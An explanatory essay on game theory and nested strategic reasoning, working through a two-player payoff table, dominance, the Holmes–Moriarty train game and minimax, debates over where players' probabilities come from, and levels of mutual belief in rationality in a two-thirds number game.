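# Strategic agents and nested rationality: predicting others who are predicting you

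## Games, beliefs and best replies

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others choose. Examples include chess, elections, wage bargaining and arms races. In an introductory textbook, Bonanno (2015) traces the field to work by the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo in 1913 and John von Neumann in 1928. The breakthrough came in 1944, when von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists, political scientists, biologists and computer scientists now use the theory, and the players can be animals or programs as well as people.

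Prediction makes these situations hard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost track of each other while hunting a stag. They can only bring down the stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and each prefers a share of the stag to a hare. A hunter who expects her partner to keep hunting the stag should do so too. But whether he does depends on what he expects of her, so she has to judge what he expects her to do, and he has to do the same.

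Since the 1980s, a branch of the field called epistemic game theory has modelled such beliefs mathematically. Its practitioners specify the moves and payoffs, what each player believes about the others' moves, what each believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. Many games have several solutions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the branch grew out of discomfort with choosing among them largely by intuition about what rational play looks like. Epistemic game theorists try to state exactly what the players would have to believe for a given solution to come about.

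### A game in a table

A game, in the mathematical sense, has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a number for each player at every combination of strategies. In the simplest games, each player makes a single decision, and a strategy is one of the options. When players move in turn, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every point at which the player might have to choose, even points that play could not reach if the player followed the plan. Players in a one-decision game can act at different times, as long as nobody learns another's choice before making their own and nobody can sign a binding agreement beforehand.

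The Stanford Encyclopedia entry contains a two-player game small enough to work through by hand. Ann picks x, y or z, and Bob picks l, c or r. Each cell lists Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob: l | Bob: c | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: z** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

If Ann picks z and Bob picks l, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 4. Both of them know the whole table. They both do well if Ann picks x and Bob picks l, or if Ann picks y and Bob picks c. Picking z is a gamble for Ann, because it gives her 4 if Bob picks r and 0 otherwise.

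### What the numbers measure

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences over outcomes, and they need not be monetary or selfish. Bonanno illustrates this with a British television game, *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she should steal, since stealing doubles her winnings if Steven splits and makes no difference to them if he steals. But suppose she likes the even split best and, when she is going to get nothing anyway, would rather Steven got something. Then she should split, whatever Steven does. The game is therefore not fully specified until we know the players' preferences as well as the prizes. Kindness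 is not a counterexample to the theory, because a kind player's payoffs already reflect it.

For some purposes, only the order of the utility numbers matters. If Alice's utility is 10 for Mexican food and 5 for Japanese food, she prefers Mexican food, and utilities of 100 and −25 would represent the same preference. Under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps also matter, because a player has to weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fairly good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when utilities can represent preferences under uncertainty. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. As *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) restates it, if these preferences satisfy four axioms, then there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first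 has a higher average utility. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the comparisons do not run in circles. Continuity requires, roughly, that if one lottery ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

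With utilities of this kind, the 4 and the 3 in Ann's column mean that she is indifferent between an outcome worth 3 for certain and a gamble that yields the outcome worth 4 with probability 3/4 and an outcome worth 0 otherwise. These utilities still cannot be compared between people, so Bob's 4 at (z, l) does not show that he would enjoy that outcome more than Ann would enjoy one worth 3 to her.

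### Ann's choice as a plain decision problem

Ann does not know what Bob will pick, but she has some view about how likely each pick is. Game theorists call a player's probabilities for what the others will do her conjecture. Suppose Ann gives l, c and r the probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The expected utility of each of her strategies is the average of its payoffs, weighted by those probabilities:

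- x: 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
- y: 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4
- z: 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

So z is Ann's rational choice, in the plain sense that it has the highest expected utility given her beliefs, wherever those beliefs came from. A strategy with the highest expected utility given a conjecture is a best reply to that conjecture. If two strategies tie for the highest, both are best replies.

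Different conjectures make different strategies rational. If Ann is sure of l she should pick x, and if she is sure of c she should pick y. If she thinks l and c equally likely, z is a best reply only when r has a probability of at least 0.4, the point at which y and z both yield 1.6. Some other conjectures make z a best reply at a slightly lower probability of r, but none does so below 4/11, about 0.36. To be a best reply, z must do at least as well as both x and y, and hence at least as well as their average. That average yields 2 on l or c and 0.5 on r, while z yields 4 on r and nothing elsewhere. Compared with the average, z therefore gains 3.5 on r and loses 2 elsewhere, and when r has a probability below 4/11 the expected gain is smaller than the expected loss.

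The calculation uses the same probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in every row, which means Ann does not think that picking z would make Bob more likely to pick r. This is a natural assumption when two people choose separately, but the case for strategic reasoning looks different without it.

The arithmetic would be the same if Bob were not a person. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn takes this as the right starting point. He argues that the other players' possible actions are just parts of the possible states of the world in a player's decision problem, and that the player needs only to assign them probabilities and maximise expected utility. He observes that people treat each other this way for much of the day, forming expectations about strangers much as they do about traffic or the weather. The textbook *From Decision Theory to Game Theory* (2025)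 likewise treats a game as a set of one-person decision problems, one for each player.

An act is rational in this sense if it serves the agent's aims given their beliefs, whatever those aims are. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, a survey for economists, connects this idea with David Hume, who held that reason can find means to our ends but cannot supply the ends. Sugden argues that the usual axioms require more consistency than Hume's view can justify, since on that view bare desires can be neither consistent nor inconsistent with one another. If he is right, someone who breaks the axioms need not be making a mistake, which is a problem for anyone who wants expected utility to be the whole of reason. His argument does not affect Ann's calculation, because her preferences satisfy the axioms by stipulation.

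### Strategies that no belief supports

Each of Ann's strategies is a best reply to some conjecture, but Bob's r is not a best reply to any. It gives him 0 whatever Ann plays, while l gives him 3 against x, 1 against y and 4 against z. One strategy strictly dominates another when it does better whatever the other players do, so l strictly dominates r. Bob's expected payoff under any conjecture about Ann is a weighted average of the rows, so l always gives him a higher expected payoff than r.

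Bob's c gives him 1 in row x and 3 in row y, where r gives him 0, but both give him 0 in row z. Game theorists say that c weakly dominates r, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better.

A strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, and the converse also holds, though this is much less obvious. Battigalli (2026) proves in his lecture slides *Justifiability and Dominance* that a strategy is a best reply to at least one conjecture if and only if no pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. In a mixed strategy, a player lets a random device choose among the options. Suppose one option yields 3 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, another yields 0 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, and a third yields 1 in any weather. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but tossing a coin between them does, because it yields 1.5 on average in either weather. The third option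 is also never a best reply, since whatever probability a player gives to rain, one of the first two has an expected utility of at least 1.5. With three or more players, the equivalence holds only if a player may think that the others' choices are correlated, for instance that two opponents tend to make matching moves.

Weak dominance is a weaker reason than strict dominance to reject a strategy. If Sarah is selfish in *Golden Balls*, stealing weakly dominates splitting, because she gets more by stealing if Steven splits and the same if he steals. Splitting is still a best reply if she is certain that he will steal, since she expects nothing either way, but not if she allows any chance that he will split. In general, a weakly dominated strategy is a best reply only to conjectures that give some of the others' choices zero probability.

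A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. In the table, x with l and y with c are both equilibria, because neither Ann nor Bob could gain by switching alone. Ann's z belongs to no equilibrium, since it does well only against r. Yet z was her rational choice earlier, so the players' rationality alone does not guarantee an equilibrium.

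### Believing and knowing

Suppose Ann instead gives r a probability of 1. Epistemic game theorists would then say she *believes* that Bob will pick r. She picks z, expecting 4, but Bob picks l and she gets 0, her worst possible payoff. Ann was rational, because z was the best reply to her conjecture, but her conjecture was wrong. Unlike knowledge, belief in this sense can be false, even though it requires a probability of 1.

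Formal models distinguish knowledge from belief using possible states of the world, each of which settles what every player does. A player's information rules out some states and leaves others open. She knows something if it holds in every open state, and she believes it if she gives a total probability of zero to the open states in which it fails. Ann's information leaves open some states in which Bob picks l, some in which he picks c and some in which he picks r. If she gives all the probability to r, she believes that he will pick r but does not know it, even if she turns out to be right. Once she has settled on z, however, she picks z in every state left open to her, so she knows her own choice.

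### Where the probabilities come from

Battigalli's slides cover rational behaviour for a given conjecture and postpone the question of how players form their conjectures. This does little harm in a decision about the weather, since Ann can look at past records and her decision doesn't affect the weather. Her belief that Bob will play r with probability 0.6 is harder to leave unexplained, because r gives Bob a payoff of 0 in every row and she knows it.

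On one view, the theory of rational choice does not rule out Ann's figure of 0.6. The best-known advocates of this view are the statistician Joseph Kadane and the political scientist Patrick Larkey, whose *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983) treats the probabilities in a game as the player's own degrees of belief. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they hold that no norm of Bayesian rationality (maximising expected utility by one's own probabilities) prescribes how a player should arrive at probabilities for the other players' choices. Whether Bob is rational, and whether he thinks Ann is, are questions of fact, and Ann should answer them with whatever evidence she has. If the evidence is that Bob picks letters on a whim, 0.6 may be sensible.

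In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, John Harsanyi objected that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought game theory could help them form reasonable expectations even where they do not expect complete rationality. But it may be hard to take the players' rationality into account while using expected utility, which decision theorists built for "games against nature", where the uncertainty is about facts that do not reason. Sugden doubts that a player can coherently treat an opponent's acts as such facts while also recognising that the opponent is rational in just the way she is.

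Both sides can agree that z is the best reply to Ann's conjecture. They disagree about what, if anything, could justify that conjecture, which gives a probability of 0.6 to a choice that is never in Bob's interest.

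## What makes an agent strategic

Ann could have reached her probability of 0.6 for Bob's r in more than one way. She may have watched him play a hundred times and seen him pick r in sixty of them. Or she may have thought about what he wants, though r never gets him anything. What makes an agent strategic is how it arrives at its conjecture, and it helps to tell three grades apart:

- A *statistical* agent treats the other players as regularities in its environment. It forecasts their choices from past frequencies, much as it would forecast rain.
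- A *motive-reading* agent predicts the others from their aims. It works out what would serve them, given what they believe about the world, and expects them to do that.
- A *strategic* agent also predicts what the others expect it to do, because their choices may depend on that.

*Strategic* is the only standard term among these names. An agent of any grade can be rational in the plain sense, which only requires a best reply to whatever conjecture the agent has.

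The grades lead Ann to different choices in her game with Bob. If she goes by the sixty plays in a hundred, she picks z. If she reads Bob's motives, she sees that l gives him a higher payoff than r in every row, so she gives r a probability of zero, which makes z worthless to her. That leaves x, which is right if Bob picks l, and y, which is right if he picks c. Bob's payoffs alone don't determine which of those he prefers. He does better with c only if the probability he gives y is greater than the probability he gives x plus twice the probability he gives z. Otherwise l is at least as good. So to predict more from Bob's aims, Ann has to ask what he expects her to do, and Bob, if he reasons the same way, is asking what she expects of him.

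Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, drew a similar distinction using Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. Crusoe's data are "dead". He may not know whether it will rain, but the weather follows fixed statistical laws, so he can deal with it by taking averages. Someone who trades with other people also faces "alien" variables, which other people control. Her actions depend on what she expects them to do, and theirs depend on what they expect her to do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that statistical assumptions cannot describe such variables, because the others follow rational principles too. That is too strong if it means that counting past actions never helps to predict future ones. A reasoner with steady habits may be very easy to forecast this way, although the counts don't show when those habits will change.

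Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory* illustrates this with an Indian tale. Monkeys steal a hat seller's stock while he naps under a tree. He throws his own hat to the ground in exasperation, the monkeys copy him, and he gathers up the hats. Fifty years later his grandson loses his hats under the same tree, remembers the story and throws down his own. One monkey comes down, takes that hat too, slaps him and asks whether the grandson thinks he is the only one with a grandfather. The grandson was relying on the monkeys to copy him, and they stopped doing so once they knew that.

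### Four test cases

Suppose a trader owns a hundred shares in a company whose shares change hands by the million every day. The price she gets depends on what other people do, so she has reason to forecast their behavior. But nobody's order depends on what they expect from her, because a hundred shares cannot move the price. She can be a statistical or a motive-reading agent, but she would gain nothing by being strategic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described the participants in the economists' model of free competition as Robinson Crusoes, each acting under fixed conditions. They hoped that large numbers of participants would make the problem easier, just as the theory of a gas of some 10^25 particles is far easier than that of the solar system, but they did not think anyone had proved this. If many traders join a cartel or a union, the decisive exchanges may take place between a few large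 groups, and each group must again consider how the others will react.

The small trader may still reason about other people's reasoning. She might buy a share she thinks is overpriced because she expects other people to think that others will pay more for it. But none of the reasoning she predicts is about her own choice, so she is not a strategic agent by the definition above.

A poker program that only counts frequencies is a statistical agent, even though its play can look cunning. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program considers bluffing 100. The bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if he calls, so it is profitable if he folds more than half the time. If the program's records show that he folds 60% of the time, it bluffs, gaining 20 chips on average, without modeling why he folds. An opponent who works out how the program operates can fold to a run of small bets,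 which costs him little, and then call the large bluffs that follow. The program's records look the same for a timid player and for one setting this trap until he starts calling the large bluffs.

Chess is harder to classify because the answer depends on how far ahead a player looks. Suppose she considers each possible move, finds her opponent's strongest reply, and picks the move that leaves her best off after that reply. She predicts his reply from his wish to win. He sees her move before he answers, so at this depth he has nothing to predict about her, and she is a motive-reading agent. If she looks one move further ahead, the strength of his reply depends on what she would play after it. She then has to assume he foresees her next move and takes it into account, which makes her strategic.

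The same calculation can also be a precaution. Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so if he misses the strongest reply, she ends up no worse off by her own reckoning. She can therefore assume the strongest reply without believing that he will find it. A chess engine that works this way does not need to predict its opponent. However, a player who always takes this precaution will not set a trap that might catch a beginner but that a stronger opponent would see through.

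A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need predictions either. In *Golden Balls*, if Sarah likes the even split best and would rather Steven had the money than nobody, splitting is better for her whatever he does. She would split whether she were a statistical, motive-reading or strategic agent, so an observer can't tell from her choice which kind she is. (This assumes that her choice is no evidence about his, which may fail for players whose choices mirror each other.) Steven can predict her choice from her preferences alone, without considering what she expects him to do.

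The need for strategic reasoning comes from the game as much as from the agent. Anticipating what Bob expects of her can change what Ann does only if his best choice depends on what he expects her to do, and hers depends on what he does. The economist Thomas Schelling called this an "interdependent decision problem" in 1960, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The philosopher Jon Elster later separated *parametric* from *strategic* rationality. A parametrically rational person takes the rest of the world as given and adjusts to it, while a strategically rational person recognises that others are adjusting to her at the same time. Plain rationality is also called parametric because it treats others' choices as fixed quantities, or parameters. The name can mislead, since a strategic agent also maximises against a fixed conjecture about what others will do, but it forms that conjecture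 by considering what they expect of it.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the regress

Morgenstern came to the problem through economic forecasting, on which he published a book in 1928. A forecast may change how people who hear it act, so the forecaster has to account for their reaction, and they may anticipate that he has done so. Morgenstern illustrated this with Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem".

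Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he hopes to catch the boat to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform. Holmes asks himself what he would do in Moriarty's place and concludes that Moriarty will hire a special train. Each man has to choose between getting off at Dover and at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, without knowing the other's choice. If they meet, Holmes dies. He gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by towards Dover. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) recounts Conan Doyle's explanation that Moriarty failed to deduce what Holmes would deduce.

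Suppose Moriarty had deduced that Holmes would get off at Canterbury. Then Moriarty should have stopped there too. But if Holmes can foresee that, he should stay on to Dover, and if Moriarty can foresee *that*, he should go to Dover too, in which case Holmes should get off at Canterbury after all. This reasoning returns to where it started, and if either man were cleverer, he would only repeat the cycle more times. Morgenstern thought that more knowledge could not end such a chain and that only an arbitrary decision could.

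By 1944 he and von Neumann had a different answer. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs that they gave Moriarty:

| | Holmes: Dover | Holmes: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty: Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty: Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 for catching Holmes and −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, von Neumann and Morgenstern counted it as a draw, because Holmes is alive but still in England. Holmes wants Moriarty's score to be as low as possible, so the game is zero-sum.

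If neither man may randomise, the most that Moriarty can be sure of is 0, which he gets by going to Dover. Holmes cannot be sure of holding him below 100 at all, because Moriarty may be waiting at either station. Randomising changes both figures. Suppose Moriarty draws lots so that he goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and to Canterbury with probability 0.4:

- If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty averages 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40.
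- If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.

Moriarty could announce these odds in advance without helping Holmes. Holmes can protect himself in a similar way by getting off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 and going on to Dover with probability 0.4, because Moriarty's average payoff is then 40 at either station. Both men mix 60/40, and each favours the station he goes to in Conan Doyle's story.

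If both men draw lots in this way, they meet with probability 0.48 (0.6 × 0.4 at Dover plus 0.4 × 0.6 at Canterbury). Holmes escapes to the Continent with probability 0.16, and the chase ends in the draw with probability 0.36. In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria Station. Carter objects that the phrase confuses the odds before the journey with its outcome, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and that Conan Doyle's ending is therefore not a mistake in game theory. He is right about the phrase, but 48% is still valid as a forecast. That figure depends on the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned. If Moriarty's payoff from a full escape had been −100 instead of −50, he would go to Dover with probability 2/3.

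### Why a safe strategy ends the regress, and where it fails

Moriarty can guarantee himself an average payoff of 40 without knowing how Holmes thinks, and Holmes can hold him to 40 without knowing how Moriarty thinks. Von Neumann proved in a 1928 paper that these two guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, a result known as the minimax theorem. Moriarty therefore cannot expect more than 40 if Holmes protects himself, and Holmes cannot expect to hold him below 40 if Moriarty does the same. The regress stops because each man now chooses at random. Even if Holmes follows all of Moriarty's reasoning, he learns only the probability of each choice.

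A player who uses the safe mix has stopped predicting his opponent and needs only the payoff table and a source of random numbers. He may also miss a higher payoff. If Moriarty had good reason to think that Holmes would get off at Canterbury with probability 0.7, he would average 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55 by stopping there, while his safe mix would still earn him only 40. Sugden also points out that a mixture never has a higher expected utility than the better of the options it mixes. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, for example, going to Dover for certain earns Moriarty 40, the same as his mix. His reason for drawing lots has to be that Holmes might otherwise predict him, which the calculation of a best reply to a fixed conjecture leaves out.

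The guarantees lose their force when one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. Sugden gives a variant of the game of matching pennies, in which A and B each choose heads or tails. A does well when the coins match and B does well when they differ:

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **A: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

B's safe mix is to play heads with probability 2/3, which earns B an average of 2/3 whatever A does. If A foresees this, A plays heads, which earns A an average of 4/3, compared with 1/3 for tails. If B foresees that, B should drop the safe mix and play tails, for a payoff of 2. If A foresees that in turn, A should switch to tails, B should then switch to heads, and so on.

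In the train game, Moriarty's loss is Holmes's gain, so the mix that protects Holmes best also leaves Moriarty nothing to exploit. In Sugden's game, B has to choose between protecting its own payoff and leaving A nothing to exploit. To leave A indifferent, B would have to play heads with probability 1/3, and B's average payoff would then fall to 1/3 if A played tails.

Playing safe can also leave both players worse off. Each of the two stag hunters can catch a hare whatever the other does, but if both settle for a hare, both get less than they wanted. Each therefore still has reason to wonder whether the other would have kept hunting the stag. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, an assessment of Elster's work, Mongin (1991) notes that many game theorists see a problem as soon as a game is not zero-sum and nobody has a dominant strategy. No choice then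 stands out as the rational one. There are exceptions, because an opponent who avoids dominated strategies sometimes leaves only one sensible reply.

### One kind of rationality or two?

If calculation alone does not end the regress outside zero-sum games, perhaps choosing among other reasoners requires a kind of rationality that Crusoe doesn't need. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), denies it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

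1. To choose rationally is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, given one's beliefs.
2. What another agent will do is a fact about an uncertain world, and one can have degrees of belief about it, as one can about an earthquake.
3. The other agent's preferences and rationality matter to one's choice only because they help to predict what that agent will do.
4. So a choice among other reasoners calls for more evidence, and for no new concept of rationality.

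Spohn started from a similar position in 1982. On this account, the three grades of agent use different evidence but are rational in the same sense.

The claim that another player's mind matters only as a guide to his acts has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Bob expects her to play x, in which case he picks l, and a 0.3 probability that he expects y, in which case he picks c. Her conjecture is then 0.7 for l and 0.3 for c. Given this conjecture, x earns her 2.4 on average and y earns her 1.6, and nothing else about Bob's thoughts affects the comparison. Kadane and Larkey made this point about games played only once, where a player can average out all of her opinions except those about her opponent's behaviour. But the averaging starts from the 0.7 and the 0.3, which Ann got by thinking about what Bob expects. The point does fail in games where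 a player cares directly about what others believe. Someone who hates to disappoint people has to know what they were expecting, even when their expectations don't affect what they do.

Stalnaker also argues that a contrast one standard textbook draws between games and decisions is an accident of how the two theories are formulated. The contrast is that an event with probability zero cannot affect expected utility in a decision problem, while what would happen at a point that play never reaches can matter a great deal in a game. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because entering would start a price war. But people acting alone also reason about things they know will never happen, as when someone keeps her hand off a stove because it would burn her. Stalnaker accepts that this reasoning becomes more complicated when other people are involved, because one also has to consider what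 they would believe.

Kadane and Larkey hold that no norm of rationality tells a player which probabilities to give to an opponent's acts. They say that several distinctions that matter to game theorists then lose their importance, including the one between zero-sum and other games. They think the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more than game theorists had allowed, presumably because repetition supplies evidence about the opponent. On their approach, Holmes doesn't need to draw lots. With the payoffs in the table, he should get off at Canterbury if he thinks Moriarty is more than 60% likely to go through to Dover, and otherwise stay on the train. Conan Doyle's Holmes gets off, which is rational if he is at least that sure that Moriarty will go through.

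Under this approach, rational players can also end up outside every equilibrium. Ann may pick x because she expects l, while Bob picks c because he expects y. They then get 1 each, although both chose well given what they expected. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* attributes the general observation to Kadane and Larkey, who did not regard it as a defect.

Harsanyi can complain that this discards information and still accept that Ann should maximise expected utility. His complaint rests on three claims: the players' rationality, and their expectation that the others are rational, is information; reasonable people use the information they have; and this information rules out some conjectures. Kadane and Larkey don't object to using information, but they regard Bob's rationality as a question of fact, so Ann needs grounds for believing in it. Once she has them,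 both sides should agree that her 0.6 for r is indefensible.

The remaining dispute is about what this information leaves open. Bob's rationality rules out r but doesn't determine whether he will play l or c, and equilibrium doesn't determine it either, because the game has two equilibria. Harsanyi thought that a theory could fill the gap. In his "tracing procedure" of 1975, the players start from probabilities and revise them by rules, both of which all the players know. If the revisions settle down, they settle on an equilibrium. Sugden replies that nobody has shown that a rational player must follow this procedure, or where the starting probabilities come from. Kadane and Larkey seem to have the stronger position on this point, at least until someone supplies the missing argument. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a 1983 comment on the exchange, proposed a middle course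 for problems such as competitive bidding, which was to build models that include both rational analysis and other influences.

Sugden himself objects to treating a rational opponent's acts as chance events, like the weather. He calls this "a fundamental error", though he grants that it looks like a harmless extension of decision theory. Experts may disagree about the probability of rain in Norwich ten days from now, but each can explain her figure using climate records, pressure readings and a theory of how they are connected. Now suppose that A and B know only the payoffs of the pennies game and that both are rational, that each knows the other is rational, and so on. To predict B, A has to predict B's probabilities for A's own choice, which depend on what B thinks A expects. A may play heads because A expects heads from B, who expects tails from A, who expects tails from B, who expects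 heads from A, and so on in a circle. Every step is consistent with both players' rationality, but so is every step of the similar circle that leads A to play tails. Sugden concludes that A has no ground for any particular probability, although the theory requires A to have one.

The regress is a strong objection to deriving the players' probabilities from their rationality alone. It doesn't apply to a player who predicts others from their habits and history, as Kadane and Larkey allow. Sugden himself says that nobody is entitled to assume that real games satisfy the condition from which his regress starts. The regress also doesn't refute Stalnaker, who says that rationality is the same concept with or without other agents but does not claim that rationality alone supplies a conjecture.

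The theory that defines those probabilities raises a more technical difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover a person's probabilities from her choices between bets. If Ann would rather win $100 if Bob picks r than if a coin lands heads, she thinks r more likely than not. Savage's method assumes that one can attach any prize to any event without changing the event. But a $100 prize for r changes Ann's payoffs and therefore the game. If Bob hears about the prize, he may expect Ann to play differently and change his own pick. Sugden observes that describing the event "Bob plays r in this game" requires mentioning Ann's own options, which Savage's framework does not allow.

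Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, went further and proved that elementary principles of game theory clash with two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance. Ordering requires a person to rank her options completely and consistently. Dominance requires, roughly, that she prefer an option that does better whatever happens. Mariotti traced the clash to a deeper conflict between the principles of strategic rationality and the practice of dividing a problem into the agent's acts and the states of nature. Keeping Ann's bet secret from Bob can answer the worry about bets, since he cannot react to a prize he doesn't know about. This preserves her probabilities in a single game, but it doesn't refute Mariotti's claim that Savage's axioms are incompatible with some of what game theorists want to say about rational play.

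A position between these two keeps a single concept of rationality but adds to it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, quoted in the slides of Stanford's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that rationality in social interaction needs enriching with assumptions about what people know and believe about each other, and warns that these assumptions have consequences. Andrés Perea's *From Decision Theory to Game Theory: Reasoning about the Decisions of Others* (2025) similarly separates rationality from reasoning about others. A player needs only plain rationality to solve her own decision problem, and reasoning about the others then limits which conjectures she may bring to it. Perea studies patterns of reasoning that include common belief in rationality and, as a further requirement, correct beliefs. He applies them to ordinary games, to games in which the players do not know each other's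 payoffs or have not thought of every option, and to games in which people care about one another's beliefs.

This division answers Harsanyi's complaint without a second kind of rationality, by treating the information that Bob is rational as a limit on Ann's conjecture. Kadane and Larkey can still reply that the limit applies only if Ann believes that Bob is rational. How much the limit excludes depends on how far her belief goes. She may believe only that Bob is rational, or also that he believes she is rational.

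## Belief in rationality, level by level

If Ann believes only that Bob is rational, she can rule out only r. To rule out more, she needs a belief about what Bob believes about her. Game theorists classify these beliefs by their number of layers. Order-1 mutual belief in rationality means that every player believes the others are rational. Order 2 means that every player believes order 1 holds, so Ann believes, among other things, that Bob believes she is rational. In general, order k means that every player believes order k − 1 holds. Common belief in rationality is mutual belief in rationality of every finite order.

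None of these orders of belief guarantees that anyone is rational, because a belief can be false. Ann could be sure that Bob is rational and that he thinks she is, and still choose badly. To predict what the players will do, we must also assume that they are rational. The handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory* sets up the combined assumption as a series of filters. The first keeps the rational players, the second keeps those who also believe that the others are rational, the third keeps those who also believe that the others passed the second, and so on.

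In the table game, Bob's rationality removes r. Ann's own rationality removes nothing, but if she also believes that Bob is rational, z goes too, because it pays her only against r. Four outcomes remain:

| | Bob: l | Bob: c |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The argument so far assumes only that both players are rational and that Ann believes Bob is. Adding Bob's beliefs about Ann rules out no more strategies. Once he gives z a probability of zero, l is a best reply if he thinks x is at least as likely as y, and c is a best reply if he thinks y is at least as likely as x. Higher orders of belief don't change this.

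Further orders do restrict the reasons the players can have. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to be in either of two states of mind. In one, she thinks l and c are equally likely and picks x. In the other, she thinks c and r are equally likely and picks z, which earns her 2 on average, as much as y and more than x. Ann is rational in both cases. Bob's best reply is l, which earns him 3.5 on average, so he is rational and believes that she is. But he does not believe that she believes he is rational, because he thinks she may be giving r a probability of one half. A second order of mutual belief rules out Bob's reasoning, although he could still pick l for other reasons.

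### Two thirds of the other's number

In other games, every order of belief changes what the players can do. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick a number from 0 to 100, fractions allowed. Each player's target is two thirds of the other's number, and each loses the square of the distance between their own number and their target. If Ann picks 50 and Bob picks 60, Ann's target is 40 and she loses 100. Bob's target is about 33.3 and he loses about 711.

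Because the loss is a squared distance, Ann's best reply depends on her conjecture only through the average number she expects from Bob. If that average is m and she picks a, her expected loss is (a − 2m/3)² plus a term that depends only on her uncertainty about Bob's number. So her unique best reply is 2m/3.

Since m cannot exceed 100, a rational player never picks a number above 66.7. If Ann is rational and believes Bob is too, she expects at most 66.7 from him, so she picks at most 44.4. If she also believes that Bob believes she is rational, she expects at most 44.4 and picks at most 29.6. Each order of belief multiplies the cap by two thirds, so with mutual belief of orders 1 to k the cap is 100 × (2/3)^(k+1).

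| Rational players with | Highest possible pick |
|---|---|
| no assumption about their beliefs | 66.7 |
| mutual belief in rationality of order 1 | 44.4 |
| orders 1 and 2 | 29.6 |
| orders 1 to 3 | 19.8 |
| orders 1 to 5 | 8.8 |
| orders 1 to 10 | 1.2 |
| common belief | 0 |

Players can reach these caps. Picking 40 makes sense for Ann if she expects Bob to pick 60, and 60 makes sense for Bob if he expects her to pick 90. But no rational player picks 90, because that would require expecting 135. So a rational Ann can pick 40 while believing that Bob is rational, but not if she also believes that he believes she is rational.

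For any number above 0, some finite order of belief rules it out, but no finite order rules out all of them. Bringing the cap below 1 takes beliefs of orders 1 through 11, and only common belief in rationality forces both players to pick 0. Experimenters use similar contests to estimate how many levels people reason through.

A small change in the assumptions, such as allowing only whole numbers, can change the result. A best reply is then the whole number nearest to two thirds of the expected average. The cap falls from 67 to 45, 30, 20, 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and finally 1. It stays there because a player who expects an average of 1 has a target of 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0. So even common belief in rationality leaves both 0 and 1 possible.

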